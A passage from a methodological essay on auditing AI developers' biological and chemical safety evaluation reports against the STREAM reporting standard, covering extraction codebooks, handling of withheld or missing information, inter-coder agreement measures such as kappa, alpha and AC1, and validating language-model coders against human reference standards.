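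A codebook writer still has to resolve two problems in the standard. Read literally, its definitions provide no grade for a report that has most of the information but lacks one minimum element. The criterion on repeating a test under different conditions also has two versions, so coders working from different pages would apply different requirements. In the main text, full credit requires clearly labeled results, or a reason for not running the extra tests. In the appendix, it requires the developer to confirm whether it has published the highest score it obtained and to state whether it checked for test questions in the training data.

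STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. The standard wasn't written for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, or for experiments on how much a model helps people with a task. Its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to other risks, such as hacking. Other documents need different forms. For example, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a standard for reports on the risks of models that developers use internally.

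### Rewriting one criterion as yes-or-no items

Medical researchers have already turned a reporting standard into an extraction form. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) checked 146 articles about formulas that predict a patient's risk. TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for such articles, has items that cover several things at once, so the team split them into separate elements. For example, they split an item on study dates into three: when recruitment began, when it ended and when follow-up ended.

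STREAM's elicitation criterion can be treated the same way. STREAM's appendix divides it into twelve elements, and the table below shows five of them as data items. The decision rules are illustrative, and a pilot would no doubt change some of them.

| Data item | Enter "yes" if the report | Enter "no" if the report |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts: how many answers did the model give to each question, and which one counted? | Has a phrase such as "one attempt" or "best of five" | Gives only the number of times the testers ran the whole test |
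| Tools: did the model have any? | Names a tool or rules tools out | Mentions tools only for other tests |
| Limits: how long could the model work on an answer? | Gives a number with a unit, such as tokens (pieces of text) or seconds | Has only words such as "extended" or "high effort" |
| Temperature: how random were the answers? | Gives the setting as a number | Has only "default settings" or nothing |
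| Prompt: what did the testers type? | Quotes at least one full sentence, with redactions if necessary | Only describes the prompt |

Two more rules apply to all five. A detail that the developer gives once for all its biological tests counts for each test, unless that test's description contradicts it. For every "yes", the coder copies the passage that justifies it.

The five items can be tried on the example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show exemplary reporting of elicitation. In it, the testers of an invented model take the best of five answers, give the model access to scientific databases and limit each answer to 16,384 tokens, so three items are coded "yes". The example doesn't give a temperature, and it describes the prompts without quoting one, so the other two items are coded "no". Coders asked whether the example gives "sufficient detail" could easily disagree, but they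 would probably agree on all five items. An auditor who thinks temperature is unimportant could drop that item without redoing the others.

A pilot helps show which categories need a clearer rule to separate them. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on testing AI agents, a second reviewer independently sorted 262 papers by main topic and disagreed with the first on 36. Twelve of those disagreements were over whether a paper was about "behavioral" or "safety" testing, so a clearer rule for separating the two might have prevented up to a third of the disagreements.

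If the auditor wants a single grade per criterion, they have to combine the yes-or-no answers again, and the rule they choose can affect the grade more than the content of the reports does. Heus and colleagues counted an item as complete only if every element was present. Titles needed four elements, and 5% of the 170 prediction models they assessed had all four. Abstracts needed twelve, and 2% had them all. Under this rule, splitting a criterion into more elements can lower the pass rate but never raise it. STREAM's "all or most" rule is more lenient but brings back some of the judgment that the small items were meant to remove. The simplest solution is to publish the separate answers alongside any grade.

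### An audit of three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. The companies had published them before STREAM came out.

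The procedure was close to double independent extraction. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately went through every element, noted the supporting details in the report, graded each criterion and wrote a short rationale. All three then met to resolve differences, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Before finalizing the grades, they sent each company's safety team a summary of the judgments about its own report and considered any objections. This step catches mistakes but gives the developer some influence over its own audit.

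Sixteen of 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one test in the reports, and eight of those were met in full. (The total is apparently 23 because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other.) Individual tests did much worse. One OpenAI test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

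No report met the other seven criteria for any test. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what would have changed the developer's conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests, because outsiders cannot look up the questions. Anthropic, for example, used 33 private "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

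The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference.

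A coder who entered "59%" and "single answer" would have extracted both facts correctly. STREAM also asks developers to point out changes to a test designer's recommended method, but SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned it. A coder with only the report could not have known that the item applied. The codebook therefore needs to specify which outside documents a coder may use, and as of what date.

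The same test causes a problem in the audit itself. To show why human comparisons matter, Reed and colleagues add experts' scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than the experts on three of the six tests and is plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor.

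Reed and colleagues felt that some subjective judgment was unavoidable even with the detailed rubric. It is hard to tell how much, because the article doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed before they met. (One of STREAM's own criteria is that developers report this figure when people grade a test.) Five days after the first version, they added a spreadsheet with the detailed assessments, but agreement can be calculated from it only if it lists the analysts' original answers separately. Agreement can't be calculated for the Gemini report because, for lack of time, only one analyst did the initial assessment.

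### What counts as one evaluation

Google DeepMind's six scores come from three sources: a version of the virology test, three parts of a biology benchmark, and the biology and chemistry sections of a benchmark about weapons of mass destruction. Reed and colleagues group them into three evaluations. If a developer gave the number of runs only for the virology test, it would have reported this item for one evaluation in three under this grouping, or one in six if each score counted as a separate evaluation.

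Other researchers define the unit differently. *Beyond Component Testing* treats each paper as one unit, however many evaluations it contains. When an article presented several prediction models of the same type, Heus and colleagues assessed only the main one or, if there was no main one, the model tested on the largest sample. This rule keeps a long article from dominating the results, but it would discard nearly everything in a 200-page safety report.

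*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Its scheme assigns each result an address with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. In the paper's example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version, as published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. An address like this would have distinguished the two versions of the virology test.

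The safest choice in a report audit is to record results at the most detailed level the report allows and group them afterwards, because splitting a combined row later means reading the report again.

### Which model a number belongs to

Developers rarely test only the model they release. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and ran its influence-campaign test on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. In April, SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological content filtering turned off. If a coder records all these results under the released model's name, readers could compare a score obtained with safeguards to one obtained without them.

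An extraction form can prevent this with three items for every score:

- The developer's own name for the version it tested.
- Whether that version was identical to the released model ("yes", "no" or "not reported").
- Which safeguards were active during the test.

STREAM's criteria include all of this. For full credit, a developer that didn't test the final version of its model must also estimate how much that version's capabilities differ from those of the versions it did test.

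Coders should not infer from a score which version of a model was tested. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the helpful-only version, even though a helpful-only model refuses fewer dangerous questions. They suggest that the training used to make a model helpful-only may reduce its performance.

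Two developers' scores for their released models on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) looked at the reports from a week when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, and found that companies often use different versions, tools or settings for the same test. Those details therefore need their own fields next to the score.

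### When the information is missing

In a clinical trial review, reviewers can record most missing items as "not reported". The form for a safety report should distinguish between the reasons an item is missing, because those reasons can reflect very differently on the developer.

| Answer | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not reported | The item applies, and the coder has searched the whole report without finding it | The developer gives a score but not the number of runs |
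| Not applicable | Something in the report rules the item out | Agreement between human graders, for a multiple-choice test |
| Withheld for security | The developer states that it has left the information out because publishing it could be dangerous | The name of a virus, marked as redacted |
| Reported in another document | The report lacks the information, but a document it cites contains it | A description of likely attackers in the company's safety framework |

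"Withheld for security" needs the strictest rule, because a sympathetic coder could use it to excuse almost any gap. Only an explicit statement or a visible redaction should count. STREAM accepts such an omission if the developer has shown the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that party's confirmation. Coders should record whether the report includes this confirmation as a separate item.

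The developers' own guidance helps in judging which omissions are surprising. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers: public, for trusted networks only, and private. It puts a sample question, with dangerous details redacted, in the public tier, yet none of the three reports from spring 2025 contained one. It puts details of elicitation in the trusted-network tier. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted these details public, but there was no consensus. A developer that leaves out its elicitation methods may therefore be following industry guidance while failing STREAM. If the developer gives no reason, the coder should still enter "not reported".

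Standards differ most on how to treat information "reported in another document". Cochrane tells reviewers to combine all the articles about a trial. STREAM gives no credit for information outside the model report, because readers should find the evidence in one place. Heus and colleagues accepted a reference to another article for four of TRIPOD's items. The question comes up often with safety reports. Khuu and colleagues found that several of the requirements behind OpenAI's GPT-5 report depended on the company's Preparedness Framework, a separate document about dangerous capabilities. A workable rule is to search only the documents that the model report cites, and to record which one had the answer.

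These decisions can change the headline figure a lot. For example, a report might contain 9 of the 20 items on a form. Of the other 11, 5 are simply missing, 2 are not applicable, 1 is withheld with an independent party's confirmation, and 3 are in other documents.

| Counting rule | Items reported |
|---|---|
| Leave out "not applicable", count only what is in the report | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Also accept the confirmed omission, as STREAM does | 10 of 18 (56%) |
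| Also accept other documents | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Also count "not applicable" as reported | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Heus and colleagues used the last rule, odd as it may look, for elements within an item. They left out whole items that did not apply. An auditor who publishes only a percentage should at least state the rule used to calculate it.

Some systems have no report to search. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery, includes an audit of 14 image and video generators. The auditors recorded separately whether a public model report existed and whether it covered child safety, because several popular systems, including Midjourney, had no report. They also warn against treating missing documentation as proof of missing safeguards.

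### Counting gaps across thousands of results

*Evaluation Cards* applies a much simpler form to far more material. Ghosh and colleagues built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software checks whether each result comes with the settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the minimum is the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. STREAM requires such details only for full credit, but it also covers matters that *Evaluation Cards* does not try to check automatically, such as whether the developer's conclusions follow from stated evidence. *Evaluation Cards* shows readers what is missing, without giving grades or pass marks.

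Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

Some of these gaps may come from the database. It draws on testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, so a temperature that a developer reported in a long PDF could be missing because nobody copied it. For tests of AI agents, two required fields, the plan for the test and its limits, were empty in every record. When nobody has filled in a field, the auditor should check the form and the collection process before blaming the developers.

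## Measuring agreement between coders

Reed and colleagues graded three model reports but did not publish how often their analysts initially agreed. An auditor who wants to publish that figure has to choose a measure of agreement, and a minimum value for it, before anyone starts coding. The same answers can score 0.44 by one common measure and 0.88 by another, so an auditor who calculated several measures afterwards and published only the highest could make many doubtful items look reliable.

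### Five measures

Percent agreement is the number of matching answers divided by the number of answers compared. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose two coders never open the reports and each enters "yes" at random nine times out of ten. Both will enter "yes" for about 81% of the reports (0.9 × 0.9) and "no" for about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on about 82%.

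Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the expected agreement, the auditor multiplies the two coders' shares for each answer and adds up the products. The random coders get a kappa of 0, and coders who agree less often than expected get a negative value. Kappa suits two coders choosing between unordered answers, such as "yes", "not reported" and "withheld for security".

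For ordered answers, such as STREAM's grades of zero, half a point and one, the size of a disagreement matters too. Weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by a weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. Suppose two coders grade 100 criteria, each gives 35 zeros, 30 halves and 35 ones, and they agree on 80. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 regardless of how far apart they are on the other 20. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.86 if they are always one step apart on those 20, and 0.43 if they are always two steps apart. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), an audit of 89 AI models for maps and satellite data, reports a weighted kappa of 0.912 on the topic where its coders disagreed most. The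 kappa is that high because the coders were never more than one level apart.

Krippendorff's alpha also starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To calculate alpha, the auditor chooses a definition of disagreement that suits the data. For categories, two answers are either the same or different, and for numbers the usual choice is the squared difference. Alpha suits an audit in which several people share the reading and nobody codes every report. When two coders choose between categories, alpha and kappa are usually close but not identical, because alpha's expected disagreement is based on both coders' answers pooled together, while kappa's expected agreement is based on how often each coder uses each category. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case.

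Gwet's AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the kappa formula with a different expected agreement. For a yes-or-no item it is:

expected agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the coders. With more than two possible answers, the auditor calculates p × (1 − p) for each answer, using that answer's share as p, then adds up the results and divides the total by the number of possible answers minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this expected agreement can never exceed 50%. Researchers mostly use AC1 for items on which nearly every case gets the same answer. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered answers.

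The free R statistics package irrCAC calculates percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 from one table of the coders' answers.

### When nearly every report gets the same answer

Suppose two coders check 100 reports for one item. Both enter "yes" for 85 reports and "no" for 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90%. Each coder entered "yes" for 90 reports, so the expected agreement for kappa is 82%, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The expected agreement for AC1 is 18%, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82, or 0.88.

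The table compares this item with a balanced one and with the two coders who answered at random. In every column the disagreements are evenly split.

| | Lopsided item | Balanced item | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter "yes" | 85 | 45 | 81 |
| Both enter "no" | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
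| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The prevalence-adjusted kappa treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely, so its expected agreement is always 50%. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports it alongside kappa and AC1 for this reason. The prevalence-adjusted kappa depends only on percent agreement, so it adds no information beyond that percentage.

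Statisticians call the drop from 0.80 to 0.44 the prevalence effect or the kappa paradox. It will come up often in a report audit, where some items get the same answer for nearly every report. Nearly all the results in Ghosh and colleagues' database lacked a basic setting, and none of the reports in the STREAM audit included a sample question. On such items, kappa can fall to exactly 0. If one coder enters "no" for all 100 reports and the other enters "no" for 99, they agree on 99%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 99%, so kappa is 0. Kappa was also 0 in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, where one coder had given the same answer every time.

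If both coders give one and the same answer in every case, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. *ragR* (2026), a paper about software for testing question-answering systems, notes that AC1 is still defined in this situation. The geospatial audit lists a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which the coders agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement can't produce a kappa of zero, so that entry is probably a placeholder for an undefined value.

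### Is AC1 a fair remedy?

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa understates how well good coders agree. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) used AC1 because its data were so lopsided that a few mistakes would have pushed kappa close to zero.

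Other critics object to how kappa and alpha define chance. Zhao, Liu and Deng examined 22 measures and their assumptions in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. Zhao argues in *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) that kappa and alpha are correct only if coders deliberately guess as much as they can, and reports an experiment in which both predicted true reliability poorly. Krippendorff has rejected most of the supposed paradoxes as products of misleading language.

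The main objection to AC1 is that it measures something different from kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* quotes the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who say that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate. The difference matters because, as the last column of the table shows, two coders who never opened a report get an AC1 of 0.78 because both favor "yes".

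For a report audit, kappa's low value on the lopsided item is a useful warning. At least one coder entered "no" for 15 reports, but both did so for only 5. If "no" means that the developer left something out, the coders agree on only a third of the possible omissions, and an AC1 of 0.88 does not show this. A kappa of 0.44 is also hard to interpret on its own, since on a balanced item it would mean that the coders disagreed about 28 reports in 100 rather than 10. The auditor should therefore publish the four counts behind each value. Percent agreement also helps, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it with alpha and kappa because lopsided answers are common in safety evaluation.

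When one answer is rare, switching to a different formula doesn't make up for having too few examples of it. If only 5 reports in 100 disclose an item, the auditor could add to the test sample more reports that probably disclose it. Kappa would then apply to the new mix of reports, not the original one, but the sample would include enough disclosures to show whether the coders recognize them.

### Where the cut-offs come from

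The most familiar scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

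Krippendorff's stricter rule accepts an alpha of 0.80 or more and allows values between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. These numbers began as the working policy of a 1969 study of television violence that Krippendorff co-wrote. People who quote them often leave out Krippendorff's advice to set the standard according to how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

Neither scale works for every measure. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels do not apply to AC1. Researchers still use one scale for both measures. For example, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of infection scans, counts 0.80 as excellent for either.

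An auditor can set a more defensible minimum for agreement by basing it on the planned claim. Naming individual developers for omitting an item requires higher agreement than reporting an average over 100 reports, where some mistakes cancel out. The auditor should also decide in advance how to handle an item that falls short, such as by rewriting the rule and testing it on new reports, or by leaving the item out of the findings.

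### One value and one interval per item

A single figure for the whole form can hide questions on which the coders agreed no more often than chance. Suppose two coders answer two questions at random, entering "yes" 90% of the time for the first and 10% of the time for the second. Kappa is 0 for each question. If the auditor pools the answers, kappa rises to 0.64, because both coders enter "yes" more often for the first question than for the second.

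Ghosh and colleagues avoided this when they built the framework behind their database. Two reviewers independently coded 730 recommendations from research on AI evaluation. The team reported agreement separately for different types of code, with kappas of 0.865 to 0.895 where only one answer was allowed and alphas of 0.916 to 0.964 where reviewers could choose several.

Each value also needs a confidence interval. Both items have 100 reports and ten disagreements, but the lopsided item's interval is much wider. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided item's kappa of 0.44, and about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced item's kappa of 0.80. If the whole interval must lie above the minimum, the balanced item passes with a minimum of 0.667 and fails with a minimum of 0.80.

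Researchers can plan the sample size around such a rule. The infection scan study needed 59 cases to have a 90% chance of showing that kappa was above 0.50. That number also depends on how high the researchers expect kappa to be. An auditor may not have 59 comparable documents, but can get more cases for some items by counting each safety test separately. Tests from the same report tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should then calculate the interval by resampling whole reports.

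### Comparing a model with two people

Agreement between two human coders gives a standard for judging a model's agreement with either of them. If two people reach a kappa of 0.62 on an item, it makes little sense to demand 0.80 between the model and either person. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) made this comparison in a study of 4,790 software engineering papers. A language model coded the papers, mostly from their titles and abstracts. Two people independently coded 100 of them without seeing the model's answers, and 88 of those had complete answers and were about AI.

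| Code | Between the two people | Between the model and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Problem studied (22 categories) | 65.9% agreement, kappa 0.624 | 67.0% to 81.8%, kappa 0.640 to 0.801 |
| Stance toward AI (3 categories) | 86.4% agreement, kappa 0.680 | 83.0% to 86.4%, kappa 0.588 to 0.679 |

On the 22 categories, the model agreed with each person slightly or considerably better than the two people agreed with each other. On stance, it did no better than they did and possibly worse. Percent agreement is hard to compare across these items because the agreement expected by chance differs. The level implied by the human figures is about 9% for the 22 categories but 57% for stance, where it is higher because most papers simply apply AI to a task.

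With only 88 papers, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 for the human kappa in the first row and 0.17 for the one in the second, so the model's 0.640 and the humans' 0.624 are practically the same. The kappas come from the same papers and share a coder, so comparing their separate intervals isn't quite right. A better method is to draw 88 papers at random from the sample, allowing repeats, calculate both kappas, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much their difference varies.

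The model's much closer agreement with one coder could mean that this coder was more accurate, or that the coder and the model shared the same misreading. Saghi and colleagues reported agreement for each pair separately and did not create an agreed answer, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. They also compared the model with 350 human-coded cases and got a kappa of 0.72, but did not say which code this covers.

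Some of the study's main findings rest on codes that humans checked little or not at all. The study reports that 92.6% of recent AI papers revisit established problems, but nobody double-coded that item, and Saghi and colleagues advise caution about it. It also reports that only 4.3% of AI papers question the prevailing approach to AI. If the 88-paper test sample had the same mix, about four of its papers would fall in that category.

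In a separate part of the study, the model coded survey answers and later recoded 150 of them. The two rounds agreed with a kappa of 0.979, which Saghi and colleagues describe as an optimistic estimate of the model's consistency, not evidence of its accuracy.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a formal pass-or-fail test. It needs at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 cases. For a report audit, it would work like this:

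1. Set one person aside. For each report, check how many of the remaining people that person's answer matches, and how many the model's answer matches.
2. Count the reports on which the model did at least as well as the person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties go into both counts.
3. Convert the counts to shares and test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, called epsilon.
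4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose coders A and B enter "yes", C enters "no" and the model enters "yes". With C set aside, the model matches both remaining coders and C matches neither, so the model does better than C. With A set aside, A and the model tie because they gave the same answer.

Epsilon reflects the time and money the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model is compared with experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a model can do somewhat worse than the experts and still pass. They accept other values if researchers justify them. An auditor whose mistakes could lead to false accusations has a good reason to choose a smaller one.

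The test requires three human coders, but systematic reviewers normally use two. With two, the test can show which coder the model is closer to, but not how the model compares with a group opinion. A review team would have to recruit a third coder for the test sample.

Lopsided items are a problem here too. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral also tended to give the top score, and it did at least as well as the person set aside in 87% of cases, compared with about 45% for other models. But over the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare answers more weight. They also warn that a model can pass by beating weak coders, so researchers should always publish how well the human coders agreed with each other.

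*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to code every case, which would help an audit that divides long reports among a team. The test needs at least three human answers per case. It repeatedly replaces one of them with the model's answer and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.70 among the human coders, disagreement may rise from 0.30 to 0.33, so alpha may fall to 0.67 in the mixed group. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger drop.

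Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. On one image dataset with known right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 cases were often enough. They recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because random answers can start to pass below 0.1. Even 0.2 is far below Krippendorff's minimum, so an auditor would first need to set a separate standard for agreement between the human coders.

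### Numbers and free text

For numbers that coders copy from a report, such as a benchmark score or the number of questions in a test, the most informative measure of agreement is the share on which the coders match exactly, once the codebook has fixed the units and rounding. Kappa doesn't suit these numbers because nearly every report has a different value.

James recommends the intraclass correlation for continuous ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the answers comes from real differences between cases rather than from the coders. It can greatly overstate agreement on copied numbers. If ten scores run evenly from 5% to 95% and one coder enters every score two percentage points too high, the coders never match, yet the intraclass correlation is still above 0.99 and the ordinary correlation is 1.

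Weighted kappa can work for small counts if the values are well spread out. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a linearly weighted kappa of 0.91 for one such count. Kappa was unstable on the study's rating scales, where most answers fell into one category, so the study relied on AC2 instead.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* measures agreement on ratings by the average distance between two raters' scores. The three experts each gave a different rating in 19.8% of cases, but usually on neighboring levels. Adding the more lenient Gemini 2.5 Pro to the panel increased the average distance significantly.

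Agreement on free text is harder to measure because two correct answers can share few words. If coders list items, such as the safeguards active during a test, the auditor can calculate F1, which is twice the number of shared entries divided by the total number of entries on both lists. If one coder lists six safeguards, the other lists five, and four appear on both lists, F1 is 8/11, or 0.73.

The Johannesburg team had GPT-5 score the overlap between each pair of longer answers from 0 to 4. The experts' answers overlapped least on questions about methodology, mainly because each expert mentioned different valid points, so a low score did not mean that anyone was wrong. The team gave up on questions that let people tick several explanations, because experts had chosen opposing options such as "appropriate methodology" and "inappropriate methodology". An auditor can avoid many of these problems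 by asking coders for a category as well as the supporting passage, then calculating kappa or alpha for the category.

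## Building the human reference standard

A team building a reference standard has to decide which documents the human coders read, what they may see while reading, how closely they must agree and who settles their disagreements. The closest existing example for a report audit is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which used a language model to extract from research papers which AI model the researchers had tested, and how. Gringras and Salahshoor registered a plan with minimum agreement values and later published their departures from it, so readers can see the effect of many of these decisions.

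Gringras and Salahshoor suspected that academics often test outdated models and then draw conclusions about AI in general. They searched a publication database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model selected 18,574 eligible papers from 112,303 candidates and extracted the data items, mostly from abstracts. They compared the tested models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers give no test date, so they usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the gap was only 3.52 points.

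### Choosing the documents

Studies differ in how they get enough examples of rare answers into the test sample. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), a study of codebooks for labeling texts, aimed for about 100 test documents per category and took every available document when a category had fewer. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of unhelpful thought patterns, included every case with an infrequent label and capped the frequent labels at ten cases each.

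*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) also oversampled rare answers to test a model that labels risky features of chatbot conversations. The model matched a human annotator on 92.4% of labels, but according to the paper, this figure describes the targeted sample and not the model's accuracy in general.

A model's sensitivity can be much higher in the checked sample than in the full set. Suppose a model goes through 400 descriptions of safety tests and finds a temperature setting in 20 of them. People check all 20 and a random 40 of the other 380. They confirm 15 of the 20 settings and find one that the model missed among the 40. Within the checked sample, the model found 15 of 16 settings, or 94%. But each of those 40 descriptions represents 9.5 in the full set, so the model probably missed nine or ten settings, and its sensitivity is closer to 61%. That estimate depends on a single miss, so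 the auditor should check many more than 40 of the descriptions in which the model found no setting.

The sample also has to cover every kind of document. Gringras and Salahshoor drew 90 papers from each of five fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning), so that law, with few papers, was represented as well as medicine, with many. They drew none from the leftover category "other", although it was one of the two largest in their collection, and only two of the human-coded papers were eventually classified there. They therefore had little basis for estimating the model's error rate on "other" papers. They estimate that 52.5% of all abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general when they correct for the model's errors in every category, but 48.5% when they leave the "other" papers uncorrected.

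In a report audit, the equivalent groups are the developers, because each has its own report format and vocabulary. An auditor who tests a model only on reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not know how well it extracts data from a smaller company's report.

### Keeping development documents out of the test

A team usually improves its prompt by trying it on a set of development documents and fixing the mistakes. The model will then do better on those documents than on new ones, so they cannot be part of the test. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a study of how researchers report human evaluations of AI-written text, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) refined their prompt on 26 papers and tested it on 125 others. Tai and Li based every change to their codebooks on development documents, not on test results.

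Gringras and Salahshoor used six rules to decide whether a conclusion is about AI in general, each written to fix a mistake they had observed. For example, "all systems" counts as specific if it refers to models that the abstract has already named. "LLMs like ChatGPT-4" counts as general, because ChatGPT-4 is only an example. Even with these rules and the randomness setting at zero, two runs of the same prompt gave the same answer for only 88.7% of the 151 papers that both runs included from the 600-paper development set.

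Choosing a model is also part of development. The registered plan named OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, but Gringras and Salahshoor switched to a version of DeepSeek V4 that cost about 7% as much per token. To justify the change, they compared several models with the human reference standard. DeepSeek's agreement with the standard on whether a conclusion was general had a kappa of 0.719, compared with 0.476 for gpt-5.4-mini. They then used the same human answers to estimate DeepSeek's error rate. This tends to make the chosen model look slightly better than it is, because part of its lead may be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

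Development documents can also influence a test indirectly if they closely resemble the test documents. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* prevents this by keeping all examples built from the same underlying case on one side of the split. Model reports need a similar rule because a developer may reuse passages from one report to the next. If an auditor refines a prompt on Anthropic's July 2026 report and tests it on the September one, the September report may repeat sentences the auditor already used to refine the prompt. Keeping each report entirely on one side of the split is the minimum, and testing on at least one developer whose reports played no part in development is safer.

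### What the coders may see

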